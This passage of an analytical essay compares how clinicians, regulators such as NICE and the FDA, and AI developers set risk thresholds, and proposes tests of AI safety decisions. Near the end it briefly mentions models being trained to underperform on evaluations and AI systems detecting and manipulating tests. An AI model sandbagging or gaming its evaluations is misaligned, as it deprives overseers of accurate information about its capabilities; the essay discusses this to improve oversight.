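
Software can apply the same standard every time. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 50 medical dilemmas, each a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them leave. Each model answered every case ten times, with a setting that allows the answers to vary. The researchers also asked 25 American physicians to decide each case once.

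For 11 of the 12 models, all ten answers were identical in at least half of the cases. The physicians disagreed with one another much more. Their typical split was 18 to 7, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers were no more likely to vary in the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005, where 0 means no relationship.

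This comparison may make the models look more unusual than they are. Each model answered ten times, but each physician answered only once and might also have given the same answer if asked again. It is fairer to compare disagreement among physicians with disagreement among different models. When Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each physician and model gave to patients' wishes, patients' benefit, avoiding harm and fairness, the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

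Four models gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled the options, and the ranking of the four values often changed when other physicians relabelled them. The percentages also apply only to the versions tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

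The models' written explanations usually included considerations on both sides, so a patient could learn that the choice was difficult, but not how many doctors would have chosen differently. A model could give one recommendation and report that doctors are divided. Making it vary its answers to match the variation among physicians would not be an improvement, because a patient's treatment would then depend on chance.

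The dilemmas measure how models weigh values and do not reveal a probability threshold. To find one, researchers would need to fit a curve to a model's decisions on vignettes with different stated probabilities, as they do for doctors. Repeating a case tests only consistency. A model that investigated every chest pain patient with a risk above 0.01%, and no others, would be perfectly consistent, but its threshold would be right only if missing a cardiac event were 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. If the threshold were wrong, the model would make the same mistake with every patient whose risk fell between 0.01% and the correct threshold.

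## Have regulators applied consistent thresholds when none was stated?

Individual doctors are a poor guide to how institutions set thresholds, because a regulator usually decides through a committee, gives its reasons in public and may have to defend them in court. Researchers have inferred regulators' thresholds from past decisions, much as others have inferred doctors' thresholds from medical records. These thresholds are in different units because one agency judges a lifetime risk of cancer, another the price of a year of healthy life and another the strength of a clinical trial.

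### Cancer risks and the cost of saving lives

In the 1970s and 1980s, American federal agencies had no explicit rule for how high a cancer risk had to be before they restricted a chemical. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, collected 132 decisions for which the agency had a risk estimate beforehand. They compared each decision with the estimated lifetime risk to the most exposed person and the number of cancers expected in the whole population.

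| People exposed | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole US population | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between these limits, agencies regulated a chemical if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not. Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were.

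The evidence for consistency is weaker than it sounds. The upper limit is 40 times the lower one for small groups and 300 times for the whole population, so agencies could disagree widely without breaking the pattern. The $2 million rule that is supposed to settle cases between the limits rests on cost figures for only 23 chemicals, some of which fall outside that range. The researchers also drew the limits after seeing the decisions and did not test them on new ones. Only six of the decisions behind the table came before 1980, so the table mostly describes regulation under the Reagan administration.

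Another problem is that the agencies made the risk estimates themselves. An official who wanted to act could have chosen assumptions that raised the estimate, as some tuberculosis doctors may have done to justify treatment. Most of the estimates were also upper limits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that saccharin could cause up to 1,200 cancer deaths a year but said the true number could be as low as zero.

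The main objection is that the agencies worked under different laws. A 1958 law on food additives bans any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Yet in 11 decisions between 1980 and 1985 on carcinogens that reach food indirectly, the FDA never required a reduction in existing risk. Under the Clean Air Act, the available technology was important. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left arsenic from zinc smelters alone because the smelters already had the best controls and stricter rules might have closed them. Agencies can therefore make the same decision about similar risks for unrelated legal reasons. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined three cases at about the same time and found that the FDA and the workplace safety agency had poorly documented the basis for their decisions.

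Thresholds look much less consistent when measures are compared by cost. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) took cost estimates for 587 American measures from public economic analyses and adjusted them to common definitions. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances, about 150 times the medical figure. Some measures saved money, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

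These figures are prices, though, and a threshold is the most a buyer would pay. A health service that buys something for $19,000 might have been willing to pay $100,000. To find its limit, researchers would need to know what it turned down, but Tengs and colleagues included measures because someone had analysed them, whether or not anyone had adopted them. A follow-up study of 185 measures, summarised by the American think tank NCPA, includes seat belts on school buses at $2.8 million per year of life saved. Only 3% of school buses had them, so this may be a price that regulators were unwilling to pay. Cost per year of life saved also leaves out other benefits, such as less non-fatal illness and less damage to wildlife.

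The same summary contains one case that looks like real inconsistency. Travis and colleagues report that the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants, largely because they would cause few cancers. The country later spent $2.8 million a year on controlling those emissions, which saved at most one life a decade. That is at least $28 million per life, 14 times the limit Travis and colleagues inferred, and inflation can explain only a little of the difference.

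### What NICE published and what it did

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments England's National Health Service should provide. It divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it brings. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. For many years, NICE normally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and wanted increasingly strong reasons to go above £30,000.

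Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, divided 229 appraisals published by the end of 2011 into 763 decisions, each for or against one treatment in one group of patients. Of these, 510 had a usable cost per QALY. They fitted a logistic regression to the roughly 430 decisions about treatments that both cost more and worked better than the alternative.

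| Cost per QALY | Recommended | Rejected | Share recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £20,000 | 167 | 15 | 92% |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | 50 | 11 | 82% |
| Above £30,000 | 70 | 114 | 38% |

The chance of rejection reached 25% at £27,000, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. NICE's revealed threshold was a third higher than the top of its published range, a much smaller gap than at the Cleveland Clinic. NICE had also said it would make exceptions, for example for life-extending treatments for patients near the end of life. Dakin and colleagues acknowledge that the £40,000 estimate is too high if their regression missed some of the reasons for exceptions. The quality of the evidence may be one such reason. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* found that NICE was more likely to recommend drugs whose trials had a low risk of bias.

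A model using only cost per QALY correctly predicted 82% of the decisions, but NICE recommended two-thirds of these treatments, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 67% of the time. The model correctly predicted only 59% of the rejections.

For 45% of the 510 decisions, NICE's documents gave several costs per QALY or only a range, so it was unclear which figure the committee had relied on. The researchers drew from these at random 100 times. In another check, they used the lowest figure for each recommended treatment and presumably the highest for each rejected one, although the paper says "minimum" for both. The model then classified 93% of decisions correctly, but choosing figures according to the decision can make a committee look consistent even if it wasn't.

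The type of disease also seemed to matter. The cost at which NICE was as likely to reject a treatment as to recommend it ranged from about £20,000 for respiratory disease to £46,000 for cancer and £56,000 for diseases of the muscles and joints. The differences for cancer and for muscle and joint diseases lost statistical significance in a simpler model. A treatment's chances did not differ significantly between NICE's committees. Thirteen drug companies, which have an interest in where the threshold lies, paid for the study.

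Individual decisions could still look inconsistent. *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis* lists the estimated probability that each treatment would cost less than £30,000 per QALY. In 2008, NICE recommended infliximab for psoriasis when this probability was 38%, but rejected pegaptanib for an eye disease when it was 58%.

NICE published a threshold range in 2004, so comparing its decisions before and after gives a rough test of whether publishing a number changes behaviour. Before then, according to *NICE and Fair?*, committees relied on their own judgement of whether a treatment was good value. Dakin and colleagues found no significant change in decisions over time, and their results closely resemble those of an earlier analysis covering 1999 to 2002. But £30,000 had been an unwritten rule from the beginning, so the committees may always have had a number in mind.

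### The new NICE range

In December 2025, the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2025). It was the first formal increase since NICE began work in 1999, and NICE (2026) announced in April that it had taken effect. NICE could not make the change until the health secretary directed it to.

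NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates and expects the new range to add three to five a year. It will not routinely reconsider earlier rejections, so a drug it turned down at £33,000 in 2024 may remain unavailable while a similar one is recommended now. It uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of very rare diseases.

The increase brings the published range closer to the thresholds NICE's committees were already applying, but further from most estimates of what the money could achieve elsewhere. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists estimates that the health service gains a QALY for every £5,000 to £18,000 it spends on existing care. If these estimates are right, approving a drug at £30,000 per QALY gives up 1.6 to 6 QALYs for each one gained. But they cover years up to 2013, and costs have risen since.

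It is too early to judge the results. In November 2026, the drug industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). NICE has also changed how it measures quality of life. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on the association's behalf that this could restrict access to drugs that improve life without prolonging it. If such a drug is now credited with fewer QALYs, its cost per QALY rises, and NICE could reject it even under the higher range.

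### One standard of evidence for every disease

The FDA uses a more exact threshold for new drugs. According to its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), conventional trials are almost always designed so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. The same limit applies to drugs for fatal cancers and drugs for mild rashes.

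In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the least harmful limit for each of 25 leading causes of early death in the United States, using steps set out in an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1 using national data on death and disability, and took this score as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. They set the harm of approving a useless drug, which comes from its side effects, at 0.07 for every disease. They assumed each drug had a 50% chance of working and looked for the trial size and limit with the lowest expected harm.

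| Disease | Severity | Best limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The best limit was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. The 2019 version gives similar figures, 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

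The calculation also works in reverse. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, a limit of 2.5% is right only if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, the researchers' own figures make rejecting an effective drug ten times as bad as approving a useless one. An agency can therefore apply one limit consistently and still weigh the same two mistakes very inconsistently. Dominitz and Manski make the same complaint about the single threshold for preventing breast cancer.

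However, the researchers examined a rule for designing trials, not actual approvals. FDA officials also consider side effects and can speed up the review of drugs for serious diseases. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. If pancreatic cancer drugs are assumed to have a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best limit rises from 27.9% to 51.2%.

More seriously, the calculation counts the full severity of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug were a cure. Yet it assumes only a small effect, an eighth of a standard deviation. If a drug removed a tenth of the harm of pancreatic cancer, the researchers' formulas would give a best limit of about 3.5%, not far from the FDA's. The model also leaves out what patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

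The FDA's nonbinding 2026 draft document would allow some flexibility in trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. A company could propose a standard that reflects how serious the disease is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Comparing institutions with clinicians

The table compares NICE's decisions with doctors' by how much the trade-off between benefit and harm, or benefit and cost, varies. For NICE and for the diagnosis of heart disease, it gives the points at which a quarter and three-quarters of decisions go one way. For glaucoma and premature birth, it gives the range that contains the middle half of staff members' thresholds.

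| Decision | Lower and upper points | Variation in the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| NICE rejects a treatment | £27,000 and £52,000 per QALY | 1.9 times |
| Specialists treat for glaucoma | 13% and 29% risk | 2.2 times |
| Paris staff rule out active care | 10% and 30% chance of healthy survival | 3.9 times |
| Hospital doctors diagnose coronary disease | 24% and 82% probability | 14 times |

NICE looks more consistent than the clinicians, though only slightly more than the glaucoma specialists. The comparison is biased towards NICE, because its committees are given a calculated cost per QALY, while the hospital doctors had to judge the probability of disease themselves. The American cancer regulators, who had no published limit, look less consistent than NICE. But they belonged to several agencies with different legal duties, so the lack of a published limit may not explain the difference.

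Committees should vary less than their members simply because individual differences average out. The in-person tuberculosis groups had 19 members each, and the average threshold of a group that size should vary less than a quarter as much as individual members' thresholds. But averaging doesn't remove influences that all the members share, such as the lists of harms that may have made the two HIV groups differ.

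Precedent and appeals probably also make regulators more consistent. NICE publishes its reasons, so a company whose drug it rejects can point to a similar drug that it accepted, and American courts can overturn an agency's rule. A doctor who treats one patient and sends a similar one home seldom has to explain why. None of these studies compares institutions that face appeals with those that don't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

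Precedent can also keep a number in use long after anyone has checked it. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the 2.5% convention to quality control in manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm than wrongly rejecting a drug that could save lives. NICE's range stayed the same in pounds for about two decades while prices rose, so the real threshold became slightly stricter each year without anyone deciding to tighten it.

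## What does the clinical record predict about thresholds for AI danger?

When NICE rejects a drug, the manufacturer can compare the drug's cost per QALY with a published range. Outsiders have no comparable range for judging a company's decision to release a powerful AI system. Developers and regulators have described in detail what a dangerous system would be able to do. But they seldom state how probable the danger must be before they act, which would be the equivalent of a clinician's treatment threshold, or how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm.

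### What the current rules name

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows a voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, last revised in July 2026. The policy lists four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards: helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts who could develop new ones, committing serious sabotage from a trusted position, and automating AI research. The numbers in the policy describe capabilities. For example, the rare experts number in the hundreds, and a model can count as automating research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost.

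When a model reaches one of these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that the model will not make attackers "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. "Significantly" could refer to the relative or the absolute increase in risk. If the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it doubles but grows by only 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it doesn't promise to state the cost ratio that any such judgement implies.

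OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses two levels of AI capability. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

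Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a threshold. Companies can meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign the code's safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, so that a company can't relax them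 just before a release. But each company chooses how much risk to accept, so two companies could both comply with the code while one tolerated fifty times as much risk as the other.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the American government should be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the proposal and his call for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. A good process would settle who decides and on what evidence, but officials would still have to choose how much risk is unacceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe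 that AI could be built safely. Someone 80% confident that AI could be built safely could stop or continue without breaking that promise.

| Rule | What triggers it | How much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Four capabilities | A "strong argument" that catastrophe is not "significantly more likely" |
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
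| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical capability levels | "Explicit determinations of risk acceptability" |
| EU code of practice | Capability tiers set by each company | Each company decides |
| Amodei's proposed law | Tests for biological, cyber and other dangers | Anything short of "an unacceptable risk" |

The triggers are capabilities or tests for them. None of the standards in the last column is a probability of harm or a cost ratio.

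### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's technical report on the model.

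Thirty-two people used Mythos 5.2, sixteen on a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on one involving rare earths. Twenty-seven of them said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven times faster. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of how original an idea was were often wrong.

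A reader can't tell from this what result would have crossed the threshold. A feasibility score of 4 might have been enough, or Anthropic might have waited for an 8. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic had also judged that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, fell short, so the two decisions show only that any threshold lies above the results to date. Boland and Lehmann likewise couldn't locate the thresholds of the three glaucoma specialists who treated none of their 50 patients.

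The probabilities are missing too. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", which could mean a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong. To estimate the probability of harm, a reader would also need to know how likely someone would be to use the capability in an attack. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability and a 1% chance that an attack would follow, the risk is 0.1%. If the figures are 30% and 5%, the risk is 1.5%, fifteen times as high. The reader would then need some idea of how many people an attack would kill and what the world would lose if Anthropic held the model back.

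Another Anthropic document, the *Risk Report* of August 2026, has the same gap. Its headings describe undetected severe misalignment as "very unlikely" and the resulting catastrophic harm as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) A reader who takes these words to mean 1% and 60% will put the chance of unmitigated misalignment at 0.4%, while one who takes them to mean 5% and 55% will put it at about 2.3%.

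Anthropic does reveal a little about its threshold by what it releases. The September system card raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, and the company released Mythos 5.1 anyway. Its threshold for that kind of risk must therefore be above what it calls low.

### Five predictions

If the people who judge AI danger behave like clinicians, their thresholds should show five patterns. Researchers can test this before any catastrophe by giving safety evaluators, executives and officials the same kinds of vignettes and direct questions they have given doctors. Most of the predictions can't be proved wrong without a cut-off for failure, though any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

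**People with similar evidence will set widely different thresholds.** Even among the middle half of the glaucoma specialists, implied cost ratios varied about twofold. Researchers could test this for AI by giving a hundred evaluators the same file on a model and telling them the probability that its release would cause a catastrophe, with that probability varied at random. The prediction would be wrong if the middle half of the evaluators had cost ratios within a factor of 1.5 of each other, which would make them more consistent than NICE.

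Anthropic partly expects this prediction to be right, since its policy warns that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Companies may also differ in how sure they need to be of a danger before they respond. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. A company that responds when it can't rule out a danger acts at a lower probability than one that waits until the danger seems likely. Anthropic admitted some uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 threshold, so it could not entirely rule that out either, but it treated the model as below the threshold. The two cases concern different dangers, so they are at most a hint that the companies' thresholds differ.

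Public arguments about AI are poor evidence about thresholds because they mix them with estimates of risk. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". They may disagree about how large the risk is, how much risk to accept, or both.

Sometimes the two sides are measuring different things. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times and possibly 3 times. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress compared with earlier trends. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not qualify if it merely kept progress steady while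 other sources of progress dried up. If METR was comparing research with and without AI tools, the model could exceed a factor of 2 on METR's measure and still fall short on Anthropic's.

**Stated limits will not match decisions.** The Cleveland Clinic's doctors stated a threshold 4 to 17 times as high as the risk at which they prescribed, and NICE tended to pay about a third more than the top of its published range. A comparable test would require a company to publish a risk limit and an outsider to estimate each model's risk before the release decision. The prediction would fail if the company kept to its limit over ten or more decisions, including at least two in which the limit forced it to hold a model back. Those two are needed because a company whose models all fell far below its limit could keep to it without ever having to hold one back.

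An outsider matters because a company can stay within any risk limit by adjusting its own estimates. Some tuberculosis doctors may have raised their estimates to justify treatment, while a developer is tempted to lower its estimates to justify a release. The EU code stops companies from doubling their limit just before a release, but a company could get the same effect by halving its estimate.

A company can also change the limit itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.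 That may be right, but a company that revises its limits as it goes will always appear to follow them. A fair test of whether it does would use the limit in force when training began.

**People's thresholds will not match how bad they say each error is.** Suppose an official believes that releasing a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one. By the treatment formula, the official should block any model with a probability of danger above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the official would act only at 5%, that threshold implies that releasing a dangerous model is only 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

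The difference is large in practice. Someone who blocks a model only when its chance of being dangerous reaches 5% would release all of a group of 1,000 models that each have a 1% chance, and about ten of them would be dangerous. By the official's own estimate, blocking all 1,000 would prevent 10,000 units of harm and cause 990.

As in tuberculosis, the official might have a good reason that the ratio leaves out. The government might be able to release the model now and withdraw it if trouble started, but this would justify a threshold of 5% only if later action prevented about 98% of the harm. Or blocking a safe model might do further harm, such as helping a hostile country take the lead, but that harm would have to be about 50 times as large as the harm the official counted. The prediction would fail if, after people had a chance to add anything they thought was missing, most people's stated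 thresholds were within a factor of two of the ones calculated from their own ratios.

The ten-point scale from the South Asian tuberculosis survey would be useless in a survey about AI catastrophe. Researchers could instead ask people how many safe models they would block to stop one dangerous one.

**Thresholds will fall as the stakes rise.** In Boyles and colleagues' study, clinicians treated unstable patients at much lower probabilities of disease than stable ones. AI companies' rules already follow a similar pattern. Anthropic sets a higher standard of protection for models that could help create new weapons than for those that could help with known ones, OpenAI extends its safeguards to the development stage for Critical models, and Google DeepMind aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. Researchers could test the prediction with a vignette in which the possible accident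 kills 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million people. If the average threshold stayed level or rose as the death toll increased, the prediction would be wrong.

The clinical evidence supports only the prediction that thresholds fall as the potential harm grows, not how far they fall. When a threshold is already low, a hundredfold increase in harm should reduce it almost a hundredfold. A person who lowered their threshold from 5% to 2% in response to a hundred times as many deaths would have moved it in the right direction, but would be treating those deaths as only 2.6 times as bad.

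**People will give unrelated answers to two wordings of the same question.** This is the least secure prediction, because it rests mainly on one imperfect correlation from the Cleveland survey. An AI version could ask people for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept from one model release and, separately, from a year of five releases by one company. A limit of 0.1% per release is equivalent to about 0.5% per year. The prediction would be wrong if the people who were strictest on one question were usually strictest on the other, with a rank correlation above 0.5.

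### Where AI differs from medicine

The biggest difference from medicine is that AI has no base rates for catastrophe. Hospitals can count how many patients get blood clots, but there are no comparable counts for advanced models. Two well-informed evaluators could put the same model's risk at 0.01% and 10%, and no records would show who was closer. Disagreement over probabilities may therefore be much larger than disagreement over thresholds, which would make thresholds almost impossible to infer from real decisions. Vignettes that state the probability avoid this problem only if respondents accept it.

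In his November essay, Amodei raises a more basic objection to treating danger as a probability. He rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build it. A doctor's diligence, by contrast, doesn't change whether a patient arrived with pneumonia. But a company still has to decide whether to release a model once its safeguards are in place, and a threshold can apply to the risk that remains. Anthropic promises to analyse this remaining risk in its reports.

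Companies also make few of these decisions and get little feedback from them. A company would need 59 releases without a catastrophe to rule out a 5% risk per release with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a 0.1% risk. This assumes that every model is equally risky, which is unlikely when each is more capable than the last. Doctors see far more cases and learn the outcomes of many, but their thresholds still conflict with their own estimates. This suggests that AI evaluators will do no better. However, doctors often decide in minutes, while AI companies spend weeks and write hundreds of pages on each decision. NICE's committees also deliberate at length, but they were only slightly more consistent than glaucoma specialists.

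The developers' commercial interest has no close parallel among the clinicians in these studies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. In the formula, lost sales add to the company's loss from a false alarm. If holding back a safe model harms the company ten times as much as it harms the public, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 for the public becomes 100 to 1 for the company, and the company's threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even if the company applied that threshold consistently, it would be too high for the public.

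The threat of lawsuits has the opposite effect, as it does in emergency medicine. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what would bankrupt it.

Competition makes the right threshold depend on who is deciding. Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but a pause by one company would avert only a fifth of the harm because rivals are building similar models. The company's ratio falls to 200 to 1, and its threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A government that could stop all the companies should still act at 0.1%. The company and the government could thus disagree about a model even if they had the same values and evidence, and researchers might mistake this for inconsistency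 if their survey didn't specify what competitors would do.

If rivals would build similar models anyway, they would also provide most of the benefits, so the public would lose less from an unnecessary pause. This weakens the argument that rivals justify a higher threshold, because the threshold doesn't change when benefit and harm shrink by the same proportion. Anthropic would answer that a company that falls behind also loses its chance to do safety research and influence the others. That loss is real but hard to measure. The risks also accumulate across companies. If ten companies each accept an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%.

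Doctors may set high thresholds for stable patients because they can wait and see them again, but some AI catastrophes would be irreversible. A developer can't count on another chance to act once an engineered pandemic has begun. The closest clinical cases are the unstable patients with suspected tuberculosis, for whom two of the three treatment thresholds were below 5%. If AI experts wanted a probability of 5% or more before acting against an irreversible catastrophe that could kill millions, they would be less cautious than doctors were in those two cases, even though far more would be at stake. At the other extreme, someone who thinks no benefit could justify any risk of extinction has a threshold of zero, and would have to block every model whose risk was not exactly zero.

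Irreversible harm also makes it important to distinguish a delay from a ban. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. Suppose a short delay sacrifices a hundredth of the benefits that a permanent ban would, and gives evaluators enough time to prevent a tenth of the harm. If the ratio of harm prevented to benefits lost is 1,000 to 1 for a ban, it is 10,000 to 1 for the delay, and the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. A regulator would therefore need at least two thresholds, much as a doctor needs one for testing and another for treating.

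### The case against stating a number, and the reply

Anthropic has tried using more specific numbers and given some of them up. Early versions of its policy included a sixfold safety buffer in its testing method. Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024, explaining that the science of testing models was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. It revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If companies can't define a capability precisely, a limit of 0.1% on the probability of catastrophe may give a false impression of precision.

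Small tests add to the problem. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* highlights how much Anthropic's biology judgement relied on labour-intensive tests with people. If 13 of 16 participants say they needed the model, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from 54% to 96%, so a published cut-off of 80% would leave the decision largely to chance.

People can also game a published number. A developer might train a model to do badly on the test used to apply it, or choose assumptions that bring the estimated risk just under the limit. The model might also game the test on its own, since Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Once a number is official, it can stay in use after its justification is gone, as the FDA's 2.5% has.

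A threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so officials can set one without a precise estimate of the risk. An official who can't tell whether a model's risk is 0.01% or 10% can still have a view on whether missing a dangerous model would be 20 times or 1,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The harm from each mistake is also uncertain, so a range would be more honest than a single figure. NICE has used a range for its cost-effectiveness threshold for two decades.

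A secret or undefined limit is easier to game than a published one, because the company can decide what the limit was after it sees the results. Mowshowitz complains that for borderline models, Anthropic collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", although he thinks it usually decides well. Evaluators could publish the cost ratio while keeping the test questions secret, and could leave the risk estimate to someone with no stake in the release. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and those third parties would need a standard to apply.

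The chest pain surveys are a reason not to expect too much from an official threshold. Emergency doctors seemed as divided three years after ACEP published its acceptable miss rate as they had been before, and an AI company could ignore an official number just as easily unless a regulator enforced it. But if a company states its own threshold, outsiders can at least see when the company departs from it.

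A stated threshold can also make precise estimates unnecessary. Suppose three evaluators estimate a model's risk at 0.5%, 3% and 20%. If the threshold is 0.1%, all three should vote to block the model, and they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the threshold is 5%, two would vote to release it and one to block it, so they should find out why their estimates differ before deciding.
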